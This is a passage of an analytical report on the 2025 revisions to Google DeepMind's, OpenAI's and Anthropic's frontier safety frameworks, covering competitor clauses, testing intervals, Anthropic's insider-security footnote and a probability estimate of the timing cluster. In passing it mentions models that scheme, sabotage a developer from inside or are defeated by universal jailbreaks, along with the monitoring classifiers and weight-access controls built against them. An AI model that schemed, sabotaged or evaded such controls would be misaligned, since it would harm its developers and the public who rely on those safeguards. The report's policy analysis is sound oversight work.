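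Theft of model weights is the clearest example. If one developer adopts very strict security and another with an equally capable model does not, a hostile state can steal the second model. The first developer then bears the burden of strict security without keeping the capability from the state. Google DeepMind makes this point about models that can fully automate AI research. It recommends RAND Level 4 security for them, despite "substantial innovation costs", but insists that the whole field must adopt it.

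Conditional promises can help solve this problem. If several companies would accept strict security provided that the others did too, each can say so without risking being the only one to adopt it. But such promises also let every company do nothing while it waits for the rest. To avoid this, companies need to say exactly what they expect from one another and be able to check whether they have done it. Google DeepMind's clause doesn't specify what other companies must do or provide a way to check that they have done it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's clauses are more useful because they define what another developer would have to do to release the company from its normal rules.

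The collective-action argument also supports only some exceptions. It applies well to expensive protections that work only if every developer adopts them. It does not justify testing models less carefully or publishing the results later, because careful testing and prompt publication help protect a company's own users and staff even if no other company does the same. Anthropic's promise to press for regulation fits the argument best, because a law binding every developer would remove the disadvantage of acting alone.

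### DeepSeek and the pressure to release faster

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and in mathematics and programming it roughly matched OpenAI's o1, one of the strongest such models then available. DeepSeek also published the weights, so anyone with suitable computers could run or modify the model. A week later, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed the new competitor and said that OpenAI would bring some of its releases forward.

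R1 also made the situation in the competitor clauses easier to imagine. DeepSeek had not signed the Seoul commitments, and METR did not count it among the twelve companies that had a framework in March. In February, Amodei said that a DeepSeek model had done worse than any other in Anthropic's tests of whether models withhold rare information about biological weapons, although he did not consider it dangerous yet. If a later model were as open but much more capable, other companies' refusals would do little to keep that information from a determined attacker.

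On 11 April, four days before OpenAI published its revised framework, the Financial Times reported that the company had given staff and outside groups only days for some safety evaluations. Earlier models had been tested for months, and the newspaper's sources blamed the change on competitive pressure. One person who had tested GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, said testers had found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

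The report fits the new framework, in which OpenAI relied more on automated tests and weakened its promise of outside checks. Both changes would suit a company that wanted to release models more often.

OpenAI's technical explanation for its faster releases doesn't rule out competitive pressure. Better methods made frequent releases possible, and rivals gave OpenAI a reason to release more often. Automated tests can be an improvement if they catch the same problems sooner, but they may miss abilities that experts would discover only after weeks of work, such as those the GPT-4 tester described.

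Safety reports were also sometimes late or missing. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March but did not publish a model card, the document that describes a model's tests and limitations, until mid-April. Google said the first release was experimental. OpenAI launched deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, on 2 February and published its safety report more than three weeks later. On 14 April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a separate safety report, saying it was not a frontier model.

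In its revised framework, published the next day, OpenAI promises to release information about test results for "major deployments". The company decides which releases are major, so it could have treated GPT-4.1 the same way under the new rules. Anthropic was more punctual, publishing a safety report for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the day it released the model in February. Competition therefore did not force every developer to delay its reports, even though all three faced many of the same rivals.

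### Rival releases and the four revision dates

All four revisions came soon after a rival's release, but that does not show that competition determined their timing. Major releases were only a few weeks apart, so almost any date that spring would have fallen shortly after one. DeepSeek's R1 was followed by OpenAI's o3-mini at the end of January, xAI's Grok 3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and Meta's Llama 4 in early April.

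R1 came out on the day of Trump's inauguration, so its date cannot distinguish competition from politics as an explanation for the revisions. Google DeepMind published version 2.0 of its framework 15 days later, which was enough time to add a sentence about other developers but hardly enough to write the rest. OpenAI published its revision twelve weeks after R1, which was enough time to write a clause about competitors in response. However, OpenAI had already announced on 7 February that a revision was in progress, and it did not cite any rival's release when it explained the update.

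OpenAI and Anthropic also had no urgent commercial need for a competitor clause that spring, because neither yet had to apply the stronger safeguards that its clause would allow it to relax. OpenAI still considered its models too limited to pose severe risks, even without safeguards. In mid-May, Anthropic still required only its ASL-2 protections, the standard below ASL-3, for all its models. The clauses prepared the companies for later competition, and adding them a few months earlier or later would have had little effect on their business.

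The link between competition and wording is much stronger. OpenAI cites the "growing number of labs producing frontier AI models" as a reason for its update, and both OpenAI and Google DeepMind added clauses that make sense only in a market with several capable developers. Competition may also have encouraged OpenAI to rely on faster tests and to promise less outside checking. Anthropic's two revisions show no comparable influence. Anthropic already had a clause of this kind and kept it unchanged, and it didn't give its commitments about competitors their own appendix until February 2026.

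## Did the companies draw the same lessons from using their frameworks?

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all say that experience shaped their revisions, and what they added to their frameworks mostly fits that claim. There is weaker evidence that experience led them to loosen rules. Only Anthropic has published a record of the problems it had in using its framework, in October 2024, before the 2025 revisions began. Google DeepMind and OpenAI later relaxed some of the same kinds of rules, but gave different reasons from Anthropic's, or none.

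### Changes announced in advance

When Google DeepMind published version 1.0 of its framework in May 2024, it listed issues it aimed to address in future versions. Several of the main additions in version 2.0 come from that list.

| Planned in May 2024 | In version 2.0, February 2025 | Done? |
|---|---|---|
| More precise risk models, and forecasts of when AI would reach each threshold | Revised thresholds and threat models, but no forecasts | Partly |
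| Better ways to bring out a model's full abilities in tests | Tests with supporting software and other aids | Partly |
| A security level and a deployment level for each threshold | A RAND security level for each misuse threshold; one deployment procedure for all of them | Yes, in a different form |
| Protection against misaligned AI | Two thresholds, with monitoring as the remedy for the lower one | Yes, as an exploratory section |
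| Chemical, radiological and nuclear risks | Included with biological risks | Yes |
| Higher thresholds in existing domains, as models improve | None | No |
| Ways to alert outside bodies and involve independent experts | An aim to inform governments of some dangers; outside testers "may" take part | Partly |

Google DeepMind had planned these additions by May 2024, so neither Trump's election nor DeepSeek's R1 can have given it the idea. But the list is weaker evidence that the company learned from using its framework, because it already knew about these gaps when it published version 1.0, and much of version 2.0 filled them. For example, it was already testing models for chemical, radiological and nuclear dangers, and only had to add those risks to the framework.

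None of the relaxations in version 2.0 was on the list. Google DeepMind said in 2024 that it expected the framework to "evolve substantially", but gave no other hint that it might drop its testing intervals or weaken its rule on pauses.

Google DeepMind released its revised framework at about the time it had planned to have the first version fully in use. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) wrote in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* that the company aimed to have the first version "fully implemented by early 2025" and expected the framework to change as the company learned from implementing it. In February 2025, Google DeepMind reported that it had applied the framework to models such as Gemini 2.0, and it presented the revision as a result of that and other work.

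However, the target was to put one version into practice, not to replace it. If Google DeepMind had mainly wanted to learn from experience, it might have used the complete framework for some months before rewriting it.

Anthropic had also announced in advance much of what it added in March 2025. In its October 2024 policy, it said it was working on thresholds that would require more than ASL-3 protections, which it would add to the policy. For models that automate AI research, it expected to require a strong argument that it had dealt with the risk of misaligned goals, as well as stronger security, especially if the models dramatically accelerated progress. In March, it split the AI research threshold into one for automating research and one for dramatically accelerating progress, and added the requirement for such an argument.

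Anthropic had said it would work out these details once a model could do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Its short public account of the March version doesn't mention this checkpoint, so it is unclear whether test results prompted the change. OpenAI gave the least notice, saying in February only that it would refine its thresholds and safeguards.

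### Anthropic's review of its first year

When Anthropic revised its policy in October 2024, it also reviewed how well it had followed the first version and reported four ways it had fallen short.

| Shortfall | Anthropic's explanation | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| It finished a round of tests three days late | Staff used the time to improve the tests | Extended the limit from three months to six |
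| It replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy test without updating the policy | The policy was ambiguous, and the new tasks were a better measure | Clarified the policy |
| Some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities | The risk of a serious underestimate was low | Began to track such gaps systematically |
| Tests in one domain were not set up to establish a sixfold safety buffer | Existing methods could not predict such a buffer with confidence | Replaced the buffer with informal forecasts |

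The missing techniques were simple, and included letting a model reason in writing before it answers and keeping the best of several answers. The buffer was meant to ensure that a model that passed its tests was still well short of a threshold, with the distance measured in effective compute.

Anthropic concluded that none of these lapses had posed more than a minimal risk. It drew the lessons that its policy needed more flexibility and that it had to track its own compliance better. It relaxed the rules on the testing interval and the buffer, but its response to the missing techniques gave its staff more work.

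The review also helps explain other changes in the October policy. Anthropic had committed to spending 1% of compute on bringing out a model's abilities. It replaced this with a general requirement to match the effort of a realistic attacker, because it had found that specific methods can become outdated. It also stopped specifying its tests in advance, since its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. In return, it promised to have an outside reviewer check about once a year whether it had followed its main procedures, though not whether those procedures had kept the risk low.

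*Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a critical commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the six-month interval fine for now but points out a loophole. Anthropic carries out a full assessment only when a preliminary check shows that six months of improvements have accumulated or that effective compute has grown fourfold, and it promises to make these checks only "routinely". The commentator would have preferred a firm promise of a full assessment at least every six months, with tests of the final model before release once models come closer to being dangerous.

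The commentator also disputed Anthropic's claim that it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models. In an earlier report on Claude 3, Anthropic said it expected that it had "substantially under-elicited capabilities", meaning that its tests had missed much of what the model could do. Still, the commentator thought better tests would probably not have shown that a model had crossed a threshold. The commentator also objected that the old rule on autonomy tests had not been ambiguous, but withdrew this objection because it was mistaken.

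Anthropic chose what to include in the review, so it may have left out worse problems. But it judged its conduct against rules it had already published and admitted breaking some of them, which makes its account of what it learned more credible.

The review mainly explains the October revision, though. The March and May versions kept a sentence from October 2024 about the lessons of the last year, so it no longer describes the year before publication.

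### What Google DeepMind and OpenAI disclosed

Neither Google DeepMind nor OpenAI published a comparable review with its revision. Google DeepMind does not say whether it kept to its testing intervals when it evaluated Gemini 2.0, whether a model triggered an alarm, or which rules proved impractical. The closest it comes to a review is citing its threat models as a reason for removing the Autonomy threshold, but it does not include the analysis behind them.

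OpenAI says its changes reflect what it has learned, but it offers little detail. For example, it gives less priority to safety drills without saying whether it ever held one or what it learned.

Some published test results support OpenAI's statement that the lower levels played no operational part. METR notes that OpenAI had rated its o1-preview and o1-mini models Medium because they could help experts plan how to produce known biological threats. A Medium rating did not block a release, and OpenAI's first framework tied security against theft to the two higher levels.

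METR also cites OpenAI's finding that its deep research tool, before OpenAI added safeguards, was close to being able to give novices meaningful help with known biological threats. OpenAI published this finding before April, and it supports the company's argument that it would soon need reliable safeguards, so the connection between testing and the new text is fairly direct here. But the finding probably doesn't explain why OpenAI began the revision, which it had announced more than two weeks before publishing the finding.

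Google DeepMind and OpenAI may have reviewed their own compliance in private. In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI promises to track and investigate possible breaches, but does not promise to publish what it finds. Anthropic has promised since October 2024 to release such information periodically.

### Similar changes, different reasons

Anthropic and OpenAI made similar changes to their testing intervals for different reasons, which suggests that they had not learned the same lessons. Anthropic wanted to test less often and more thoroughly, while OpenAI wanted to test quickly enough to keep up with its releases. Google DeepMind gave no reason for its change.

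The companies' reasons for no longer treating self-replication as a separate trigger were more alike. Anthropic judged that lighter protections would be enough, as did Google DeepMind for misuse, while OpenAI thought it did not yet understand the danger well enough to set a threshold.

OpenAI also moved closer to other developers when it removed persuasion from its framework. Anthropic had said in a footnote to its October 2024 policy that it recognised the potential risks of highly persuasive models but did not understand the ability well enough to make commitments about it. Of the twelve frameworks that METR compared in March 2025, only OpenAI's and Nvidia's covered persuasion. OpenAI may therefore have come to share a view that was already common. But most of the other companies had never tried to use a persuasion threshold, so their view did not come from experience with one.

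The companies agreed most closely about the limits of test scores. Anthropic dropped its fixed tests partly because they could miss new risks or indicate danger too early, and asked staff for a reasoned argument instead. OpenAI's Safeguards Reports and Google DeepMind's wider use of safety cases also rely more on argument, although Google DeepMind did not give the limits of tests as its reason.

### What the companies borrowed

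Some of this agreement came from copying. OpenAI cites Anthropic's policy as the parallel for its own Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports. The version it cites had been in force for only 15 days when OpenAI published its revised framework, but Anthropic had introduced both reports in October 2024, so OpenAI had six months to adopt the idea.

OpenAI adopted the format of Anthropic's reports but followed their burden of proof less closely. When it is unclear whether a model has reached a threshold, Anthropic automatically applies stronger protection, while OpenAI leaves the decision to its Safety Advisory Group.

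OpenAI does not say which of its five criteria for tracking a risk draw on Meta's framework. The most likely is the requirement that a harm be "net new", because Meta says, in a passage quoted by METR, that it sets its thresholds by how far AI would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Meta published its framework only after signing the Seoul commitments, so OpenAI was probably borrowing an approach to risk that had received little testing.

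Another similarity, between Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks, is unacknowledged. In October 2024, Anthropic created a list of abilities that needed serious investigation but did not yet have a threshold, with cyberattacks as the first entry. Six months later, OpenAI introduced its Research Categories, which serve much the same purpose. OpenAI may have taken the idea from Anthropic or arrived at it independently.

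The companies also drew on some of the same outside work, including that of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI, and the British government's AI Safety Institute.

| Source | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's work on securing model weights | Recommends a RAND level for each misuse threshold | Does not cite it | Lists it as guidance for ASL-3 security |
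| Safety cases | Requires them for misuse thresholds and cites a template from the British institute | Requires similar reports under another name | Describes its assessments as inspired by them |
| Frontier Model Forum | Cites its paper on the components of a framework | May use its feedback in choosing risks | Discussed which risks to prioritise with other companies there |
| METR | Cites its 2023 proposal and thanks it for advice | Does not name it | Credits it with introducing the approach |
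| British institute | Thanks it for advice | Does not name it | Plans to share lists of worrying weapons-related abilities with such institutes |

Many of these sources predated the 2025 revisions. Google DeepMind had already compared its security levels with RAND's in May 2024, and other industries had long used safety cases. Anthropic said in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (October 2024) that it drew on risk management in other "high-consequence industries". The common sources can explain why the texts became more alike, but not why the companies published them within a few months of one another.

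Outside researchers were also pressing for changes. Shortly before the Paris summit, *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) argued that developers should build safety cases into their frameworks and agree on common measures of dangerous abilities, starting with discussions at the Frontier Model Forum. Pistillo worked at Apollo Research, a safety organisation that Google DeepMind thanks for its advice on version 2.0. Google DeepMind had already included safety cases in version 1.0, so the idea did not come from his paper, but the paper shows that it had support outside the companies.

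According to Pistillo, critics had three complaints about safety frameworks: they were too vague, too narrow and too hard to verify. He also noted that OpenAI's first framework did not cover scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals. Google DeepMind's section on deceptive alignment and OpenAI's new research on models that undermine safeguards addressed the complaint about narrowness. But the two companies also dropped their numerical testing intervals, which made their frameworks vaguer and harder to verify. They may have done so because of their experience using the frameworks, but many outside critics wanted the frameworks to be more specific and easier to verify.

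A company can learn from a rival's mistake without repeating it. Anthropic published its self-review partly in the hope that other companies would benefit from it, but Google DeepMind and OpenAI do not mention it. Google DeepMind's footnote listing its sources links to Anthropic's original announcement from 2023.

Companies can also copy a weaker rule, as may have happened with the competitor clauses. If one developer replaces a number with a general standard, others can do the same even if the number caused them no trouble. OpenAI's criteria carry a similar risk, because a test that Meta devised for its own list of dangers gave OpenAI grounds for shortening its longer list. Similar wording therefore does not show that each company found the same problem.

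### How to tell a lesson from a loosened promise

A company can drop a rule it finds burdensome and call this a lesson from experience. It may be sincere, because a rule that takes up too much staff time is a real practical problem, but outsiders need more than the company's word to judge whether the change was justified.

Readers can first look for a published reason specific to the rule, since a general reference to experience would fit any change. They can then check whether the company has released test results, or a record of what went wrong, to support that reason. Finally, they can check whether the company tightened anything in return, especially against the danger the old rule addressed. A company that only wanted to save money would have little reason to replace one demanding rule with another.

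Anthropic's longer testing interval meets these standards fairly well. The company gave a specific reason for the change, reported the late round of tests and asked for more thorough assessments in exchange. A three-day delay would hardly justify doubling the limit by itself, but some tests also left out techniques, which supports Anthropic's claim that its teams had been rushing.

Among the changes made in early 2025, OpenAI's Safeguards Reports look like a lesson from using its framework. OpenAI called its old method flawed, although it did not explain the flaw or publish an example of the method failing. The new method also requires more work, because OpenAI must choose how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and set a level it has to reach. OpenAI expects to reuse many safeguards from one release to the next, so the extra work should shrink over time, and the framework no longer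 sets one fixed limit for all models. Still, repeating the old tests would have been easier, so OpenAI is unlikely to have changed its method to save effort.

Google DeepMind's decision to drop its testing intervals looks more like a loosening of its commitments. The company gave no reason and published no record of how well it had kept to the intervals. Its new plan to test exceptionally capable models is only a partial substitute, because the company decides which models those are.

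Anthropic's experience partly supports Google DeepMind's decision to drop its testing schedule. Google DeepMind had also aimed to test after every three months of fine-tuning progress, and its staff may have found this as rushed as Anthropic's did. But Anthropic responded by extending its interval to six months, and Google DeepMind could have done the same. Anthropic also kept its rule of testing after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which is stricter than the sixfold increase that Google DeepMind abandoned. Its experience therefore does not support dropping that part of the schedule. Google DeepMind may have had a good technical reason for dropping it, but it has not published an explanation, so outsiders cannot tell whether it had found a better way to time its tests or simply wanted more freedom.

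## Could separate company calendars, or chance, explain the cluster?

All three companies launched new models in the spring of 2025, and a launch can make a company revise its framework whatever its rivals are doing. This explanation fits Anthropic best, because both of its revisions changed rules that its next major model, Claude Opus 4, was about to trigger. OpenAI published its framework the day before a launch, which may explain the date but not why a revision was ready. The link is weakest for Google DeepMind. If each company was following its own schedule, the dates fell close together by chance, which would not have been very unusual.

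### The launches around each revision

| Revision | Company's own launches soon afterwards | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's FSF 2.0, 4 February | Wider release of Gemini 2.0, 5 February | 1 day |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25 March | 49 days |
| Anthropic's RSP 2.1, 31 March | Claude Opus 4, 22 May | 52 days |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework 2, 15 April | o3, 16 April | 1 day |
| Anthropic's RSP 2.2, 14 May | Claude Opus 4, 22 May | 8 days |

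The one-day gap between Google DeepMind's new framework and Gemini 2.0 is weaker evidence of a connection than it seems, because the company had already evaluated the model under the old framework and published the new one as part of a larger Google announcement. Gemini 2.5 Pro came seven weeks later, so Google DeepMind did not need to rush the framework out for it in early February.

OpenAI had a practical reason to publish the new framework before it released o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI says it publishes its framework findings with each frontier model, and it lists six earlier examples, from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5. If the new framework had come out a week later, o3 would probably have needed a report in the old format, with a score for persuasion. Instead, o3 was the first model OpenAI released under version 2.

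The one-day gap could still be a coincidence, since OpenAI was launching something every two or three weeks. OpenAI also did not mention o3 when it announced the framework. It had been working on the revision since at least early February, so the o3 launch may have determined the publication date but is unlikely to have prompted the revision.

The timing of Anthropic's March revision fits its preparations for Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that the company's previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did not need ASL-3 protections but had improved on some tests related to biological weapons. After launching that model in February, Anthropic decided to give its next, most advanced model ASL-3 protections even if it had not yet established that they were necessary, because it wanted to have them ready early and start improving them.

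Before releasing a model under ASL-3, Anthropic also had to confirm that the model did not need the stricter ASL-4. That required thresholds above ASL-3, which version 2.1 added. The March text of Anthropic's policy requires the company to add any such thresholds while it upgrades a model's safeguards. Anthropic does not say that Opus 4 determined the date of the revision, but it would have needed a revision of this kind before launching the model.

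Version 2.1 also withdrew the earlier promise to define the next level's tests in advance, which Anthropic would otherwise have had to fulfil when it launched Opus 4. On the day of that launch, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused the company of abandoning one of its earliest promises. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and denied that Anthropic could change its commitments at any time. The board must approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission.

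### What version 2.2 changed

Anthropic's May revision concerned the ASL-3 Security Standard, which is meant to stop most attackers from stealing a model's weights. The standard covers criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate spies and Anthropic's own employees, among others. It does not cover states that specifically target the company, or about ten non-state groups with comparable resources. A footnote defines how much protection against employees the standard requires.

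In March, the footnote promised controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". It did not define either phrase. The May version of Anthropic's policy promises controls against "basic insider risk" and excludes both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised ones. It also adds two definitions:

- A **basic insider** does not have persistent or time-limited access to systems that process model weights.
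- A **sophisticated insider** has persistent access to such systems, or can request time-limited access.

Despite its name, the second definition is based on access, not skill. A junior engineer who can request an hour on the right server therefore counts as a sophisticated insider, while a highly skilled hacker in the accounts department counts as a basic one.

Excluding state-compromised insiders changed fairly little, because the standard already left out states that targeted Anthropic by compromising its staff. The larger change was that the May text no longer required Anthropic to protect against any employees with access who might steal the weights for themselves or for a criminal gang. The March text had required protection against most of them.

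Anthropic gave a reason for each of the two thresholds that require ASL-3 security. The danger at the weapons threshold, CBRN-3, comes from large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards. Anthropic thinks a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, is more likely to lead to this than theft. It adds that relatively few employees might be able to steal a model, so they do not significantly affect the risk. At AI R&D-4, the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work, Anthropic is mainly concerned that a model might sabotage the company from inside, which does not require theft.

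The argument about weapons is incomplete. A single employee could steal and publish the weights, giving everyone who downloaded them a model without safeguards. Anthropic wrote in its ASL-3 report that stolen weights would give attackers the persistent, unrestricted access central to its threat model. If theft mattered so little, the same reasoning would also justify weaker protection against outside thieves, which Anthropic did not propose.

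### ASL-3 and Claude Opus 4

Eight days after the new footnote took effect, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 as its first model under ASL-3. The model clearly outperformed Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some weapons-related tests, and some outside testers said its behavior was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tried. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, did not come close to the threshold.

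The deployment safeguards were narrow. Anthropic trained separate AI models, called classifiers, to monitor users' questions and Opus 4's answers and block certain dangerous information, at first only about biological weapons. The aim was to prevent long, repeated help with making a weapon, not to block single facts anyone could look up. Anthropic also paid outside researchers to find universal jailbreaks, and planned to retrain the classifiers when someone found one.

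Anthropic introduced more than 100 new security controls. One limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model weights. Because the weights are very large files, stealing them would take a long time, giving Anthropic more chance to notice. Another control requires employees to give a reason and get a second person's approval before accessing the weights, and their access expires automatically. Anthropic had expected ASL-3 to need 5–10% of its staff in security and related work, and it reported 5.2%.

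The approval rule makes theft harder for the employees whom the new footnote in version 2.2 excludes, so Anthropic had not given up on protecting against them. Anthropic also promised in *Activating ASL3 Protections*, its launch announcement, to keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insider threats. But it no longer had to show that these defences were good enough.

Anthropic's policy required it to meet the ASL-3 standard once it could not rule out that Opus 4 needed it. The step was therefore less voluntary than it sounded when Anthropic described it as a precaution. Anthropic used that description because it had not yet determined whether the model needed the protections.

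### Did Anthropic lower the standard in order to meet it?

The day after the launch, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, accused Anthropic of "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute". In *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* (2025), he welcomed the new safeguards but questioned whether the change to the footnote was minor. Anthropic had not said how many employees had access to "systems that process model weights", and he thought a large share of the technical staff might. Criminal gangs often break in by taking over an employee's account, so weak protection against those employees could also mean weak protection against the gangs, which ASL-3 is supposed to stop.

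Greenblatt had some sympathy for Anthropic's view that theft matters less at the weapons threshold, but pointed out that someone might steal a valuable model for other reasons and let it spread. He objected more strongly to the reasoning about AI research, because a model that can do a junior researcher's work could help a less careful developer advance much faster. ASL-3 security also has to be enough for every model between that level and the next threshold.

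He also suspected that Anthropic had been breaking its own policy before it changed the footnote. A company that meets the old standard has little obvious reason to relax it a week before a launch. Failing to meet it would have had serious consequences, because the policy requires interim measures that give the same level of assurance, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network. If those are impossible, Anthropic has to delete the weights. It also has to pause training on any model at least as capable until the required security is in place.

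But the timing does not prove a breach, and Greenblatt listed innocent explanations himself. Anthropic might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too expensive to keep. A late security review might have found a weakness that the company covered with interim measures until the policy changed. Or the company might have decided only after 14 May that it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, although that would have left just eight days before release.

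The release of Opus 4 could also explain why Anthropic added definitions when it did. Before the release, the company had to write a report showing that it met each part of the standard, and staff writing the report would have had to decide what "most insider risk" meant. This would not explain why the definitions excluded every employee with access.

The new wording did not end the confusion. In November 2025, Habryka argued in *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could steal Claude's weights from their own data centres if a senior executive approved it. ASL-3 requires protection against corporate spies, so he thought Anthropic was probably in violation. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 in all its cloud environments.

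Habryka says Clinton also told him that the May update addressed his concern. This suggests that Anthropic counted some people at its cloud providers as insiders. Habryka had taken "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff. He estimated that the wider reading could cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, compared with the 50 to 100 he had expected.

An Anthropic employee in the same discussion, whom Habryka calls Holden, disputed that thousands of people at these partners had authorised access to the weights. He had assumed that "sophisticated insider" meant someone with that authorisation, but the footnote refers to access to the systems that process the weights. After asking around, he was still "not sure" why Anthropic had worded it that way, and said he would push for a clearer version. If people inside the company could not explain the wording six months later, outsiders had little chance of judging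 in May how much protection it removed.

Anthropic has not published enough to show whether its security met the March standard. But the approaching launch of Opus 4 gave the company a reason to act in May, whether it was avoiding a breach of that standard or clarifying a vague footnote. The launch explains a change to this one footnote much better than any summit, election or rival's model does.

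### How likely is such a cluster by chance?

Even if each company had its own reasons for its date, the revisions could have fallen close together by chance. This report's own rough calculation of how often that would happen assumes that three companies each revise their framework once in a given period, independently of one another, and that every date is equally likely. Let x be the fraction of the period that the cluster takes up. For 70 days in a year, x is 70/365, or about 0.19.

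One company has to go first. Suppose it is Google DeepMind. There are two cases:

- **Google DeepMind publishes before the last x of the period.** This has a probability of 1 − x. Each of the other two companies then has a chance of x of publishing within the next x, so the chance that both do is x². This case contributes (1 − x)x².
- **Google DeepMind publishes during the last x of the period.** This has a probability of x. The other two must publish in whatever time remains, which is equally likely to be any length from 0 to x. The chance that both do is the square of that length, which averages x²/3. This case contributes x³/3.

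Together these make x² − (2/3)x³. Any of the three companies could have gone first, so the total probability is three times as large:

3x² − 2x³

For two companies, the probability that their dates are more than x apart is (1 − x)². The probability that the dates fall within x of each other is therefore 1 − (1 − x)², or 2x − x².

| Cluster | Chance over one year | Chance over two years |
|---|---|---|
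| Three companies within 70 days (4 February to 15 April) | 10% | 3% |
| Three companies within 99 days (4 February to 14 May) | 18% | 5% |
| Two companies within 70 days, without Anthropic's minor revisions | 35% | 18% |

The one-year figures are probably more realistic, because two of the three companies had published their previous version less than a year earlier. The last row is also a fair way to count, since Anthropic's revisions were minor. Counted that way, such a cluster would happen by chance about one time in three.

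Anthropic also revised its policy more often than the calculation assumes. It published three new versions in the twelve months to 14 May 2025, any of which could have been part of a cluster. If Anthropic has three random dates in the year and the other two companies have one each, the chance that all three publish within a 70-day period rises from 10% to about 21%.

### Why the figures cannot settle the matter

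Even these percentages are too low, because people picked out the period from February to May 2025 only after seeing the revisions. A similar cluster in the autumn of 2024 or a year later would have raised the same question, so the relevant probability is the chance of a cluster at any point in the years someone might have looked at. If each company revises once a year, the chance of a 70-day cluster in at least one of two years is about 18%, even without counting clusters that run from one year into the next.

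The choice of companies has a similar effect. Twelve companies had frameworks in March 2025, which makes 220 possible groups of three. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic are a more natural group than most because they published frameworks first, but a cluster at three other companies could have prompted the same question.

The assumption that every date is equally likely is also doubtful. Anthropic's list of versions shows two revisions six weeks apart in spring 2025, then none for more than nine months, then five between late February and early July 2026. One company's revisions can evidently cluster without any influence from its rivals.

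The companies' dates may also not have been independent. The Paris summit may have been a common cause, and competition may have brought the companies' launches, and therefore their framework revisions, closer together. A very small probability of the dates clustering by chance would have been evidence of some connection between them, but would not have shown which one.

With only three companies, a single date can change the result. OpenAI's February promise would have allowed it to publish its new framework on 4 July, eleven weeks later than it did. A late model or a slow review could have caused such a delay. The cluster would then have lasted 150 days. The chance of one that short within a year is 37%, so the pattern would have been ordinary instead of mildly surprising.

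## Do later revisions support any of these explanations?

Google DeepMind and Anthropic kept loosening some of their promises after the spring of 2025, which counts against any explanation that applies only to those months. Later revisions provide clearer evidence of motive. In 2026, Anthropic cited politics as a reason for changing its policy, and OpenAI announced a rewrite after a security breach.

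*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every public version of twelve companies' frameworks. The collection includes seven new versions from Google DeepMind and Anthropic after May 2025, but no new version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework from that period.

| Date | Version | Time since the company's previous version |
|---|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | Google DeepMind's FSF 3.0 | 7½ months |
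| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic's RSP 3.0 | 9½ months |
| 2 April 2026 | Anthropic's RSP 3.1 | 5 weeks |
| 17 April 2026 | Google DeepMind's FSF 3.1 | 7 months |
| 29 April 2026 | Anthropic's RSP 3.2 | 4 weeks |
| 26 May 2026 | Anthropic's RSP 3.3 | 4 weeks |
| 8 July 2026 | Anthropic's RSP 3.4 | 6 weeks |

### Google DeepMind's regular intervals

Google DeepMind has published its four versions at fairly even intervals of 263, 230 and 207 days. The company promises only to review its framework "periodically", so the pattern may not be deliberate. But if the first interval had been as short as the later two, the second version would have come out between 10 December 2024 and 2 January 2025. So Google DeepMind could have had a revision ready that winter without the Paris summit, although the summit may have persuaded it to wait a few weeks.

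The next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, also weakens the case that the summits acted as deadlines. Google DeepMind had published a version of its framework in the week before both the Seoul and Paris summits, but it published none in the week before New Delhi, and its next version came two months after the summit.

In version 3.0, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation, which covers models that people could misuse to change others' beliefs and behaviour in ways that cause severe harm. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own framework five months earlier. The same US administration was in office both times, so American politics evidently did not prevent a large developer from including the subject. However, Google also had European regulators to consider.

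Version 3.0 was looser in other respects. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a review of twelve companies' frameworks, found that some commitments seemed to have weakened between versions "without clear justification". One change was that Google DeepMind removed the numerical example from the lower of its thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. Zhu, who drew partly on this review, lists several other changes.

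| Subject | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold for AI research | A model can speed up AI progress, or has already done so, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | A model has already sped up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates |
| Safety cases | Staff will update them through red-teaming | Staff may update them if they consider it necessary |
| Internal oversight | Three named councils | An "appropriate governance function" |
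| Monitoring after release | A list of what the monitoring draws on | Monitoring, without the list |
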